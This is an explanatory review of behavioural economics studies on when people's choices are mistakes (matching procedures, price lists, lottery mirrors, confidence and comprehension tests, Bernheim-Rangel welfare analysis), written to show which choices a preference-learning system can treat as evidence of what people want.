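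### Tasks whose rules people misread

Some tasks look simple because the best answer is easy to state. Many school and hospital placement systems ask applicants to rank their options and use a procedure under which an honest ranking can never do worse than a dishonest one. The best answer is therefore to rank the options in order of preference, but an applicant has to understand the procedure to see why this is safe.

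Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer studied the system that matches applicants to graduate psychology programmes in Israel. Some programmes offered the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants could rank the two versions separately. Ranking the funded version first couldn't hurt their chances of getting the unfunded place, but about a fifth of applicants either ranked the unfunded version higher or left the funded one off their list. A learner that treated these rankings as true preferences would infer that about a fifth of applicants preferred not to have the scholarship. More plausibly, they thought that asking for too much would count against them, as it does in many other parts of life.

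Even experienced people make these errors. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) tested 1,714 medical students who had just taken part in the American residency match, which assigns new doctors to hospitals. The match had given them strong reasons to learn how such procedures work, but 23% still misreported their preferences in a similar ranking task with money at stake.

Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, measured how well people could state a value that the experimenters had fixed. Each of 244 participants received a card that the experimenters would buy back for $2. Participants wrote down the lowest price they would accept for it, then uncovered a price drawn at random. If the random price was at least as high as theirs, they received the random price, and otherwise $2.

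The best price to write is $2. Someone who writes $3 and uncovers $2.50 misses a gain of 50 cents, while someone who writes $1 and uncovers $1.50 sells a $2 card for $1.50. Economists widely use this method to measure what things are worth to people because participants do best by writing their true value. Only about 17% of participants wrote a price within five cents of $2 on their first attempt. Many behaved as though they would receive whatever price they wrote, which would have made it sensible to ask for more than $2.

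Unusual tastes don't explain the errors in this experiment, because the card had a fixed value of $2. If the item had been a mug with no fixed value, a learner could not have detected the errors and would have recorded them as preferences.

### Slips on trivial judgements

Some judgements are so simple that people can hardly misunderstand them, such as which of two lights is brighter when one is many times as bright. Trained observers still get a few of these wrong because they blink, lose concentration or press the wrong button. Psychologists who study perception call the share of such errors the lapse rate. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in a widely used guide to analysing perception experiments, put it at 0 to 5% for most human observers.

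Even a low error rate on simple choices can distort what a learner infers about harder ones. Suppose Ruth makes a hundred choices between dishes that differ in value by 10 and picks the worse dish twice. Under the Boltzmann formula with b = 1, the chance of an error on each choice is about 1 in 22,000, so two errors are extremely unlikely. A learner that estimates b from the data must lower it to 0.39 to fit them. It then predicts that she will choose correctly only 60% of the time when the gap is 1, compared with 73% at b = 1. Wichmann and Hill showed the same kind of distortion in perception data and recommended estimating the lapse rate separately.

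Some apparent lapses may also have a purpose. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) trained rats to judge whether flashes and clicks came at a high or a low rate. The rats made fewer errors on the most obvious trials when they could both see and hear the signal, and their errors shifted when one answer began to bring a larger reward. Simple inattention doesn't explain this pattern well. The researchers argue that the rats occasionally tried the other answer to find out whether it had become worth choosing. Ruth might order the salad now and then for the same reason, without considering it a mistake.

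### Uncertainty weakens people's responses

*Behavioral Attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2025) reports 30 main experiments on many kinds of decisions, with 8,199 participants including those in follow-up experiments. Each main experiment varied one number that ought to matter and measured how strongly people responded to it. For example, participants decided how many tedious tasks to do at different wages, how much to save at different interest rates, and how much to give away when there was some chance that the gift would be lost.

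After each decision, participants also said how likely it was that they had failed to make the best choice given their own preferences. Enke and colleagues call this cognitive uncertainty. In every experiment, participants reported at least some of it for most decisions.

In 28 of the 30 experiments, people responded less to the number when they were less sure of their decision, and in 26 of these the link was statistically significant at the 10% level. On average, responses weakened by a third as the stated chance of having chosen wrongly rose from 0 to 50%. For effort and wages, they weakened by 87%.

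The researchers explain this with a simple model in which people know roughly, but not exactly, what would be best for them:

average decision = λ × (best decision) + (1 − λ) × (default)

The default is what a person would do before looking at the number, and λ falls from 1 towards 0 as the person becomes less sure. A participant who has no idea how much work a wage of 30 cents justifies will do a moderate amount, and will do about the same at 40 cents.

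This causes a systematic error in the learner's estimates that more data won't remove. In one of the paper's examples, the best amount of effort is the wage divided by a number κ, which measures how unpleasant the work is. If Ruth's λ is two-thirds, her effort rises with the wage only two-thirds as fast as it should. A learner that assumes she chooses the best amount of effort will estimate κ at one and a half times its true value and conclude that she dislikes the work more than she does.

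Eight of the experiments had correct answers, so responding too little in them was an error, not a sign that people who feel unsure care less about wages or interest rates. In one, participants divided a trainer's hours between two horses as the trainer's share of each horse's prize money changed. People responded less than they should have in all eight, and they again responded least when they were unsure. Increasing incentives tenfold in five experiments made no meaningful difference.

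These experiments also provide the best support in this literature for the easy-choice assumption. Enke and colleagues named in advance "simple points" at which they expected a decision to be easy, such as a wage of zero. At nearly all of these points, the typical participant reported no uncertainty or almost none. Among the problems with correct answers, people made smaller mistakes on those they were more certain about, with an average correlation of 0.68. So people mostly know when a problem is easy, and they do better on it.

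But the simple points are not very informative about preferences. A learner can infer from Ruth's refusal to work for nothing that she dislikes effort to some degree, but nearly everyone does. The researchers also acknowledge that their problems usually depend on one clearly visible number. They don't claim to explain the opposite kind of error, in which people respond too much to something irrelevant, such as a familiar name on a list. In one extra experiment, they varied a number that a fully rational person would have ignored, and they found no significant link between uncertainty and how strongly people responded.

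### Lottery errors without a lottery

When someone pays $5 for a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50 on average, it is hard to say whether they made a mistake or just enjoy long shots. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tried to find out by removing the risk from the choice.

Participants saw a description of 100 boxes, for example 90 that each contained $25 and 10 that were empty. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the version Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, they would receive the total contents of all the boxes divided by 100, which in this example is $22.50 for certain. To value a set of boxes, participants went down a list of sure amounts that rose in steps of $1 and marked where they began to prefer the sure amount. The mirror involves no risk, so anyone who values this example at something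 other than $22.50 could end up with less money, whatever their attitude to gambling.

People usually overvalue unlikely gains and undervalue likely ones, and do the reverse with losses. Prospect theory describes this fourfold pattern. In Oprea's main run, with 184 people, the pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Participants also gave losses more weight than gains, and this effect was about 80% as strong in the mirrors. Those who deviated most in the lotteries tended to deviate most in the mirrors too, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea classed 82% of participants as showing the pattern in mirrors, where it can only be an error.

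Another 90 participants made similar errors even though they saw four boxes instead of a hundred, which made the arithmetic easier. Errors were smaller among 113 university students who had more training and five times the incentives, but the fourfold pattern was still 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

If this is right, much of what economists have measured as taste for risk reflects the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth. A learner that fitted risk preferences to such valuations would be learning how people handle that difficulty.

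#### The dispute over confused participants

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in 2025, and Simonsohn explained their argument on the research blog Data Colada. They point out that 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions in the instructions. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued every mirror at exactly what it paid, while the median valuations of lotteries still followed prospect theory.

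Some participants valued a strictly worse prospect more highly than a better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25. About 3% of participants did this in earlier studies, but 21% did in Oprea's. Even among those in Oprea's study who answered every comprehension question correctly, 12.4% did.

Confusion alone could produce Oprea's pattern. Suppose 80% of people value mirrors correctly and the rest mark the list at random between $0 and $25, so that their answers average $12.50. The average valuation of the $2.50 mirror is 0.8 × 2.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $4.50, and that of the $22.50 mirror is $20.50. These averages make people appear to overvalue unlikely gains and undervalue likely ones, although 80% made no error and the rest answered at random.

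In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) responds mainly that the median hides the errors, because it shows none as long as the middle valuation is correct. Even among participants with perfect comprehension scores, the mean valuations of mirrors differed from the correct ones in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the difference was highly significant for every task in the pattern. About three-quarters of all deviations were in that direction.

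Oprea also objects to counting comprehension errors as lasting confusion. The questions were meant to teach, and participants could retry each one until they got it right, with no incentive to do so the first time. The error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half between the first question and the last. People who made more errors in training also deviated more afterward, in lotteries as well as in mirrors. If they had only mistaken mirrors for lotteries, their lottery valuations should have been normal.

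The reply establishes that careful participants still make errors in mirrors, mostly in one direction, but not that a shared mental shortcut causes them. In the example with random answers, the mean is wrong and the median is right, just as in the disputed data. Random answers also err mostly in one direction, since nine out of ten answers on a list from $0 to $25 will be above $2.50.

Oprea answers in *Reply to Data Colada* that mirrors were designed to detect careless responses of this kind. Both sides accept that inattentive answers can look like a taste for risk, but they disagree about earlier studies. Banki and colleagues seem to have the better argument there, because a group in which 21% of people give incoherent valuations is a poor guide to groups in which 3% do.

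Replacing the list with a direct choice should help, because people who answer at random then push the result towards 50–50 and cannot create a majority for the wrong option. Wu ran such an experiment in 2025 and found that people treated lotteries and mirrors very differently. But Vieider, in a 2023 follow-up that Oprea cites, found that people made nearly identical simple choices between mirrors and between lotteries, and nobody has reconciled the two results.

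#### What counts as a preference

In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that riskless choices can show the fourfold pattern but criticises what Oprea concludes from it. Kahneman and Tversky, who proposed prospect theory in 1979, never claimed that the pattern was rational or that it occurred only with risk. They derived it partly from general facts about perception, such as how people judge brightness and temperature, so finding it in riskless choices supports their theory.

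Wakker thinks much of the confusion comes from the word "preference". Economists normally use it for whatever people choose, including their mistakes. Oprea uses it only for the ranking that matters to a person's welfare, and says so in a footnote. The statement that the pattern doesn't come from preferences is false under the usual meaning, and under Oprea's meaning it repeats what Kahneman and Tversky thought.

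A preference learner tries to infer preferences in Oprea's sense from preferences in the economists' sense, which are the only ones it observes. Wakker mentions work that does this by using prospect theory to estimate the distortions in people's choices and then remove them. This method works only if the analyst already accepts that the distortions are errors.

Later evidence suggests that people's valuations can be systematically biased even when they understand the task. Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, asked 252 people to value pairs of gambles with the same average payout, such as a 2% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $3. On average, participants valued the $30 gamble more when they stated values as amounts of money to be won with a 20% chance, but valued the $3 gamble more when they stated values as chances of winning $30. Four ways of asking produced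 four different patterns of ranking across the pairs. Random errors that cancel out on average can't explain this if people have stable preferences. Shubatt and Yang conclude that a learner should distrust the level of any single valuation but can learn from the difference between two that are equally hard to make.

### Slips, misunderstandings and consistent biases

People in these studies make three kinds of error, and a learner can partly tell them apart by what makes them go away. A slip, such as pressing the wrong button, usually disappears when the person chooses again. Someone who misunderstands the options will repeat the error until somebody explains the options properly. A consistent bias remains after both repetition and explanation.

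| Task | How often people got it wrong | Most likely kind of error | Was it simple for them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious perceptual judgements | Up to about 5% | Slips, perhaps some exploration | Yes |
| Ranking a place with and without a scholarship | About a fifth | Misunderstanding of the procedure | Only to the analyst |
| Pricing a $2 card | About 83% | Misunderstanding of the rules | Only to the analyst |
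| Health plans (Bhargava and colleagues) | Most employees | Misunderstanding, repeated the next year | Only to the analyst |
| Index funds with clear fees (Choi and colleagues) | Over 80% not wholly in the cheapest | False belief about past returns | Partly |
| Repaying two credit cards | Nearly half of spare repayments misdirected | Consistent bias | Yes, once both rates are side by side |
| Valuing mirrors (Oprea) | 82% leaned the way lottery valuations do | Disputed | Only to the analyst |

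The boundaries between slips, biases and misunderstandings aren't sharp. Random marks on a price list are slips, but they shift the average in one direction, as a bias would. The older workers who kept missing out on their employer's contributions after reading about them might have had a bias, or might not have understood the explanation.

How much harm an error does to a learner depends less on how common it is than on whether it repeats. Suppose a company asks its staff nine times to choose between two funds that differ only in charges, and they pick the expensive one 20% of the time. This could happen in two ways:

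- Everyone slips on a fifth of their choices, independently each time. A learner that goes by each person's majority of nine choices will be wrong about 2% of them.
- One person in five has misread the column of charges as a column of returns, and picks the expensive fund every time. The learner will be wrong about 20% of them.

Suppose people choosing between a cheap and an expensive fund pick the expensive one by mistake 20% of the time. If these errors are independent, the majority of a person's nine choices will be wrong about 2% of the time, and more repetitions shrink that figure towards zero. But if 20% of people make the same mistake every time, a learner that follows the majority will be wrong about those people however many choices it observes. It will also assign a high probability to the wrong answer. If it assumes independent errors at a rate of 20%, each choice of the expensive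 fund multiplies the odds that the person wants it by 4. Starting from even odds, nine such choices raise the odds to 4⁹, or about 262,000 to 1.

Data from more people doesn't necessarily help. When a fifth of the staff misread the form, the learner can still infer that most people prefer low charges. But with the health plans, as with the Linda problem, most people make the same mistake, so the learner can't infer what most of them prefer.

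A learner can avoid becoming too confident by allowing for errors that repeat. Suppose it assigns a 5% chance that Ruth has misread a form and will always pick the opposite of what she wants on it. The odds that she wants low charges then cannot rise above 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, however often she picks the cheap fund on that form. If she also picks the lower charge on a savings account and on a loan, and her chance of misreading each form is an independent 5%, the odds can reach 19 × 19 × 19, or 6,859 to 1. The learner therefore gains more from seeing several different easy choices than from seeing the same one many times. But if the same false belief about charges affects her choices on all three forms, the extra choices add almost no evidence.

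Researchers could recognise most of these errors because another option dominated the one people chose. Without dominance, a bias that survives repetition and explanation looks exactly like a preference. For example, nobody would call it a mistake if people split their spare time between two hobbies the way they split repayments between two credit cards.

Whether people choose what they prefer on easy decisions therefore depends heavily on who judges the decision to be easy. When people can see at a glance that one option is better, they seem to err a few per cent of the time, which a preference learner could tolerate. If "easy" instead means that an economist can prove in two lines which option is better, the assumption that people choose what they prefer is false, sometimes for most of them.

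The health plans and the $2 card may well have been hard decisions, but calling them hard only after seeing the errors makes the premise impossible to refute. The learner has to classify a decision as easy before it sees what the person chose. It could possibly use the person's own uncertainty to do this. *Note on When are Decisions Improvable* discusses lottery experiments that Bernheim and colleagues ran to test whether uncertainty reliably indicates mistakes. Uncertainty would have identified the investors who sensed that they had chosen badly, but probably not a participant who was sure that the right price for a $2 card was $3.

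## Rules for deciding which choices count as evidence

Welfare economists have a version of the preference learner's problem. To judge whether a tax or a new pension rule makes people better off, they need to know what people value, but they can't trust every choice to reveal it. They usually start with all of a person's choices and discard the suspect ones. They call the remaining choices, which they accept as evidence of what the person values, the welfare-relevant domain.

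An economist who finds nothing wrong with Ruth's pension choice keeps it as evidence, but a learner that uses the easy-choice assumption discards it unless something indicates that the decision was easy.

### Choices that conflict

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) divides a choice situation into the available options and the ancillary conditions, which are features of the setting that may affect what people choose but shouldn't matter to someone choosing on their behalf. The order of the funds on Ruth's form and an irrelevant number she has just heard are both ancillary conditions.

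Drawing this line takes judgement. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature keeps its meaning when somebody else makes the choice. If an adviser must give Ruth a red car or a green one, he can ask which she would pick, because the colour is the same whoever chooses. The moment at which she decides does not keep its meaning, because it describes her act of choosing and not the car. Bernheim and Rangel count hunger as part of the circumstances in which a person enjoys an option, and the weather would presumably count the same way for an umbrella.

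They then define a ranking that uses only choices. Option x ranks above option y if the person never passes over x for y:

x P* y if and only if y is not in C(X, d), for every situation (X, d) in the welfare-relevant domain where X contains both x and y

Here X is the set of options, d is the ancillary conditions, and C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose from X under d. If choices between two options conflict, neither ranks above the other. Suppose a bidder would pay up to €40 for some chocolates after hearing a low number and up to €50 after hearing a high one. The chocolates rank above €39 and below €51, but they are not ranked against any amount in between.

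This ranking can't be circular if the domain includes a choice from every finite set of options. If soup ranked above salad, salad above pasta and pasta above soup, Ruth could choose nothing from a menu of all three, because she never chooses a dish when one ranked above it is available. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that their ranking compares more pairs of options than any other that never places an available option above one chosen in the domain.

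### Removing a choice made under misunderstanding

Suppose Ruth chooses among three funds that differ only in name and charges. The cheap one charges 0.2% a year, the middle one 0.8% and the familiar one 1.5%.

| Funds on the form | Where the charges appear | Ruth's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, middle | In a table | Cheap |
| Middle, familiar | In a table | Middle |
| Cheap, familiar | In a table | Cheap |
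| All three | In a table | Cheap |
| All three | In footnotes | Familiar |

If all five choices count, they settle only one comparison. The cheap fund ranks above the middle one, because Ruth never picks the middle fund when the cheap one is available. The familiar fund ranks below both others on the forms with a table but above both on the form with footnotes, so it has no definite place in the ranking.

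Bernheim and Rangel would remove a choice if the person misperceived the options because of a failure of attention, memory or forecasting. One of their examples is an American visitor to Britain who looks left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. The visitor's step into the road isn't evidence of wanting to be hit. Evidence for removing a choice can come from something other than choices, such as a test of what the person knew. If Ruth is asked what the familiar fund charges and says 0.3%, an analyst can remove the last row of the table. The remaining choices rank the cheap fund above the middle one and the middle one above the familiar one, without conflict.

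They define a mistake as a choice made in a suspect situation that choices in non-suspect situations contradict. Similar reasoning ruled out the greedy account of Ruth, on which she wanted everything she did, once an easy choice had contradicted a hard one. The analyst needs evidence of misunderstanding as well as the contradiction. Removing the first four rows instead would rank the familiar fund above both others. Removing choices can settle more comparisons but never fewer, so an analyst who wants a definite answer can usually get one by removing enough choices.

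Bernheim and Rangel are wary of relying on what a person chooses most often, because the person may understand the options only in rare situations. If nearly every provider puts its charges in footnotes, most of Ruth's pension choices will be ill-informed.

They also consider counting only simple choices between two options, the rule in their paper closest to the easy-choice assumption. They think this rule could have merit if people process information better in simple choices, but it can bring back circular rankings. Suppose Ruth picks soup over salad, salad over pasta, and pasta over soup, but picks soup when all three are on the menu. If all four choices count, nothing ranks above soup, so an adviser can recommend it. If the analyst drops the choice from the full menu because it was harder, every dish ranks below another, so the adviser can't recommend any of them.

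### The same payment, described twice

*Evaluating Deliberative Competence* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, 2021) reports the fullest test of using simple choices to judge complex ones. Participants said how much money now would be as good as each of ten future payments, once when the payment was described simply and once when the description was complex. For example, the simple description might promise $20 in 36 days, and the complex one the proceeds of $10 invested for 36 days at 2% a day, compounded daily, which also comes to about $20. The researchers didn't tell participants that the descriptions matched.

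They interpret the gap between the two valuations as a possible loss. Suppose Ruth values the payment at $14 when she reads the simple description and at $10 when she reads the complex one. If she reads the complex one and is offered the investment for $10.50, she refuses and misses a gain of $3.50. At a price above $14 or below $10, her misunderstanding makes no difference. It can cost her at most $4, the gap between the valuations.

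The researchers used this measure to compare two kinds of financial education. In the first experiment, people watched a video on compound interest taken from a popular investment guide. In the second, they watched the same material with practice questions and automatic feedback. Control groups learned about another financial topic.

| | Video alone: control | Video alone: taught | With practice: control | With practice: taught |
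|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a test | 39% | 68% | 37% | 69% |
| Value of a future dollar, complex description | 59 cents | 73 cents | 60 cents | 75 cents |
| Average gap between descriptions | 24 cents | 23 cents | 26 cents | 19 cents |

The two kinds of education worked equally well by the first two measures, which earlier evaluations typically used. People usually underestimate compound interest, so a higher valuation looks like an improvement. But the gap narrowed reliably only when people practised. The video alone raised valuations generally, even among people who had already overestimated compound interest, so it did about as much harm as good.

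Ambuehl and colleagues also split the video in two. One group got the explanations without the rhetoric, and their test scores rose but their valuations hardly changed. Another group got mainly the rhetoric, including a remark attributed to Einstein that compound interest is the most powerful force in the universe. Their scores rose only a little, but they valued a future dollar at 78 cents. A preference learner observing this second group would have inferred that they had become keener to save.

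The rhetoric also narrowed the average gap, to 20 cents, which is a difficulty for the method. If most people err in the same direction, pushing everyone the other way can shrink the average gap even if few of them understand more.

The method takes simple choices as the standard without testing them, but those in this experiment look odd. In the control groups, people valued a dollar promised in 72 days at about 70 cents. They must have been very impatient or doubted that the money would come. Ambuehl and colleagues prove that many such biases do little to distort their comparisons. If Ruth thinks there is only an 80% chance that the researchers will pay, both of her valuations fall by about a fifth, and so does the gap between them. The gap still correctly shows which kind of teaching helped her more. But it doesn't help a learner estimate how patient she is, because even her simple choices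 make her look more impatient than she is.

### Three tests for a suspect choice

Someone still has to decide which choices are suspect, and an equivalent but simpler choice isn't always available for comparison. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three tests that economists use, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. The paper calls a choice improvable if someone with the same information and aims, but unlimited skill at calculation, would have chosen differently.

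In the main experiment, 999 people each made 20 choices between two bags of coloured tickets. In a typical risky task, every ticket in one bag paid $16, while half the tickets in the other paid $30 and the rest nothing. The sure payment was $1 above the gamble's average payout in half of the tasks and $1 below it in the other half, so someone who cared only about averages would have taken the sure payment half the time. People took the sure payment 74% of the time, which shows risk aversion over small sums.

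Other tasks divided all the chances of winning by five, for example offering a 20% chance of $16 against a 10% chance of $30. People picked the safer bag 15 percentage points less often in these tasks, although by the standard theory of rational choice under risk, the change shouldn't affect anyone's preference. This well-known pattern is called the common ratio effect.

Each risky task had a riskless version in which every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, written as a calculation such as 0.5 × $30. In the riskless version, one bag paid more than the other, so the researchers could identify every error.

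#### Checking understanding

In the first test, people fill in a table with the chance and payment for each colour of ticket, and an analyst discards any choice whose table contains an error. People who completed the tables before choosing made errors in 11% of the tables for risky tasks. They took the sure payment 75% of the time when their table was correct and 67% of the time when it was wrong, so this test gives no reason to treat risk aversion as a misunderstanding.

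Out of every 1,000 choices in the riskless tasks, people got 106 wrong. The test caught 79 of these errors and missed 27, or about a quarter. It also flagged 149 correct choices.

Bernheim and colleagues suggest that people who worked out both payments and then took the smaller one didn't trust their arithmetic, since when only one bag needed a calculation, they mostly took the one that didn't. The test probably misses more errors in risky tasks, where people have to work out more than which of two amounts is larger.

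#### Asking for confidence

The second test is to discard choices in which people reported low confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. About 11% of choices between a safe option and a gamble scored below 50. People took the safe option in only 43% of these, compared with 78% of the rest, so discarding them makes risk aversion look stronger.

#### Matching patterns of error

The third test is to check whether the same pattern appears in a task where it can only be an error. Oprea used this test in a disputed comparison of lotteries with riskless mirrors. Among people who made all their choices before filling in any tables, 24% of riskless choices were wrong, and the errors resembled risk aversion. People took the bag that matched the sure payment 64% of the time, when 50% would have been correct. The common ratio effect also appeared, at 14 percentage points versus 17 in the risky tasks. By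 this test, the apparent risk aversion and the common ratio effect in the risky tasks are both errors.

### Why the tests disagree about risk aversion

A learner using the confidence test would conclude that people dislike risk even more than their choices suggest, while one using pattern matching would conclude that the dislike isn't a preference. Bernheim and colleagues traced this disagreement to problems with both tests.

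They asked 600 new people why they had felt less than fully confident, and offered eight possible reasons. Four of these implied that the choice could have been better, such as not having understood the options or having used a shortcut. The other four, such as being nearly indifferent or having picked an option that might not pay, did not imply this. For risky choices, people gave their top rating to a reason of the first kind 22% of the time and to one of the second kind 87% of the time, with ties counted in both. The most common reason was that the option they had picked was risky, which a person can say while still being sure that the gamble was worth taking.

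The researchers repeated the study with the more precise question that Enke and colleagues use to measure cognitive uncertainty. Even then, reasons that implied a poor choice ranked first only 38% of the time.

Confidence was a much better signal in the riskless tasks. People who felt surer were more often right, and about half of their doubts concerned the quality of the decision. But researchers can check what confidence means only in tasks with right answers, and its meaning seems to change in other tasks. That is a problem for using confidence to learn from choices like Ruth's lunch, which have no right answer.

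Pattern matching failed because people mistook riskless tasks for risky ones. In 12% of riskless tasks, people who filled in the tables before choosing listed several possible payments for at least one bag. In those tasks, they chose much as they did with real gambles. Where they recognised no risk, they took the "safe" bag 53% of the time, close to the correct 50%. Reminders that there was no risk also weakened the pattern in the riskless tasks but left risk aversion in the risky ones almost unchanged. So most of the match came from people applying their attitude to risk where there was none, which doesn't suggest that the attitude itself is an error.

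The experiments show that an analyst's choice of test can determine in advance whether a taste counts as a true preference. They don't prove that risk aversion over a few dollars is one, because people might make errors with gambles that have no counterpart in the riskless tasks, and the understanding test could miss those errors too.

### Whether there is a rational agent inside

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) raises a more basic objection to any correction of choices. It describes the common practice of treating departures from standard rationality as mistakes and reconstructing what people would have wanted if they had reasoned correctly. It argues that this practice presumes a rational agent with settled preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent does.

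Suppose Ruth takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is. She knows both desserts well and has misread nothing, so an economist who wants to know which she would choose if she reasoned correctly has no faulty reasoning to correct. Perhaps she just wants cake more when she sees it first, and there is no further fact about which she prefers. If so, a preference learner has no single ranking of cake and fruit to recover.

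Bernheim accepts much of this. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2008), he had already objected that looking for true preferences presupposes that they exist. A person who chooses by following a checklist can be perfectly consistent without pursuing any underlying goal.

He also doubted that choices could reveal well-being even if people had clear goals. In his example, a man always splits a prize equally with a partner because he would feel guilty otherwise. The man might be happier if someone else imposed an unequal split in his favor. Asking him whether he would like that doesn't help, because he would feel guilty about saying yes.

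Bernheim answers by defining welfare in terms of choice itself, as he and Rangel do, without making any claim about what lies behind it. The position of the cake is then an ancillary condition, and neither cake nor fruit ranks above the other. In *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021), he replied directly to Sugden and criticised Sugden's alternative, which judges policies by the opportunities they give people. Thoma (2020) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework can survive Sugden's criticism, but only if economists rethink its moral basis.

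The reply works best when an analyst removes a choice because the person got a fact wrong. Anyone can check whether Ruth knew that the fund charged 1.5% without a theory of her inner self. Removing her choice of cake because she "really" cares about her health would require such a theory. Bernheim and colleagues make a similar point about the claim that people drink too much sugary soda because they give health too little weight. Researchers can show that drinkers overlooked the risks or had false beliefs about them. But if a drinker knows all the consequences and still thinks the soda is worth it, no further evidence could prove that judgement wrong.

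A learner that has to put either cake or fruit on Ruth's tray can't leave them unranked, as an economist can. It could ask her which she wants, or copy what she does at whichever counter she is standing at. Neither method requires it to decide which she would want if neither food were placed in front of the other.

### Letting people revise their own choices

Another way to avoid assuming an inner agent is to appeal to standards that people accept for themselves. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends a version of this idea, in which purified preferences are the ones a person would have if their attitudes were coherent. This version assumes that people care about coherence, but not that they have a hidden process of perfect reasoning inside them.

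In their 2022 paper *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested whether people see choices that break standard rules of rational choice as mistakes. People first said which of several rules they wanted their decisions to obey, with money at stake, and then chose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke a rule they had endorsed, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let them reconsider. Many people wanted to follow the rules, and many changed their choices to fit them.

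Letting people review their choices helps with circular preferences, where logic alone doesn't identify the mistaken choice. If Ruth sees her circular choices among soup, salad and pasta side by side and changes one, that is a reason to discount the original choice. If she says that she likes variety, that is a reason to drop the rule that preferences can't be circular.

Giving the revision more weight than the original choice requires a further normative assumption. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice between choices is another choice, made under its own conditions, and that choices alone give no reason to rank it above the others. In this case a researcher has just pointed out an inconsistency, which may lead some people to make their answers consistent out of politeness. Still, people who revise a choice have both the rule and the conflicting choices in mind. Cherniak applies a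 stricter standard to beliefs a person is thinking about, and by that standard the revision is better evidence than the original choice.

### Which mistakes a learner should fear more

Bernheim and colleagues hold that discarding a good choice is worse than keeping a bad one. One reason is that analysts can combine several tests, so a test that misses many errors is still useful if it rarely flags good choices. But combining tests also discards more good choices. If three independent tests each flag 17% of good choices, as the understanding test did in the riskless tasks, together they discard 43% of them. The other reason is that governments may use evidence of mistakes to overrule what people freely chose, and a liberal should demand strong proof before allowing that.

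The practical reason is weaker for a preference learner, because a discarded choice is only lost data. In the riskless tasks, choices with a correct table were right about 28 times as often as they were wrong, and choices with a faulty table about twice as often. If errors are independent and fall equally on both options, discarding the flagged choices would lose only about 2.5% of the information a learner could extract from the whole set, while treating all the choices as equally reliable would lose about 17%.

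Keeping a misleading choice can do much more harm than discarding a good one, because a learner that counts each repetition of an error as independent evidence becomes almost certain of the wrong answer. A learner with too little evidence can ask another question, but it has no reason to ask once it is almost certain. It should therefore usually exclude choices more readily than an economist would.

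Discarding choices does little harm only if it doesn't depend on what the person chose. Suppose Ruth makes a hundred choices between a gamble and a sure payment, and takes the gamble in 50 of them. She feels unsure after half of her gambles, because they might not pay, but never after taking the sure payment. A learner that discards her unsure choices keeps 25 gambles and 50 sure payments, and estimates that she gambles a third of the time instead of half. More data only increases its confidence in this estimate. Before using any sign of a bad choice to discard data, a designer should check whether it appears more often after one kind of option than another.

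A learner can give a doubtful choice less weight instead of discarding it, as Horter and colleagues do. To set the weight, the learner needs to know how often such choices are wrong. Bernheim and colleagues could measure this error rate in their riskless tasks, but nobody can measure it directly when people choose lunch.

How far the political reason applies depends on what the learner does with its conclusions. If it ignores Ruth's tick and moves her pension to the cheap fund without telling her, it has overruled her, and the economist's demand for strong proof applies in full. If it only suggests that she compare the two funds, wrongly discarding her choice wastes about a minute of her time.

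## From easy choices to hard ones

A learner that keeps only Ruth's easy choices can help her with hard decisions only if those choices contain the information the hard decisions require.

Imagine that each pension fund has a score from 0 to 3 for low charges and another for avoiding arms manufacturers. Ruth wants both, so a fund's value to her is

value = a × (charges score) + b × (arms score)

where a and b are positive weights. Between a fund scoring (3, 3) and one scoring (2, 1), she picks the (3, 3) fund at once. So would anyone with positive weights, even if a were a thousand times b or b a thousand times a, so the learner finds out nothing about how the two compare. If she picks a (3, 1) fund over a (1, 2) fund, then 3a + b > a + 2b, which simplifies to a > b/2. The learner now knows that the weight on charges is more than half the weight on avoiding arms. It still can't advise her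 between (3, 1) and (2, 3), because the better fund there depends on whether a is more than 2b.

The weights make no difference when one option dominates, so such choices are good for catching mistakes but useless for finding the weights.

Easy choices that involve a trade-off are more useful, up to a point. Suppose Ruth can pay extra for a train that saves her an hour, and the hour is worth £20 to her. She finds the decision easy if the extra fare is less than a third of that or more than three times as much, which is a ratio of at least 0.5 on Shubatt and Yang's measure of ease. She accepts at once at £6 and refuses at once at £65. From many such choices, the learner can work out that the hour is worth between about £7 and £60 to her. But she finds the fares in that range hard, so her easy choices don't show which of them she would accept.

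The learner could do better by detecting where she starts to hesitate. If it is told that she hesitates over fares from a third of the hour's value to three times that value, it can multiply the lowest and highest of those fares, £6.67 and £60, and take the square root to get £20 for the hour. It would then be using her hard choices as evidence, even if it ignored what she picked.

Easy choices help most when a decision is hard for some reason other than the options being close in value. For example, if a learner knows that Ruth prefers lower charges, it can do the reading and arithmetic for her when she faces the list of forty funds.

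### What has to carry over

To use an easy choice as a guide to a hard one, a learner has to assume that the same features matter in both, with the same weights, and that they combine in a known way, such as by addition. If Ruth starts to care more about arms manufacturers when a war breaks out, or considers them only when a fund charges less than 1%, the calculation above gives the wrong answer. These assumptions go further than the premise that a fund is worth the same to her on any form, because they also cover funds she has never seen.

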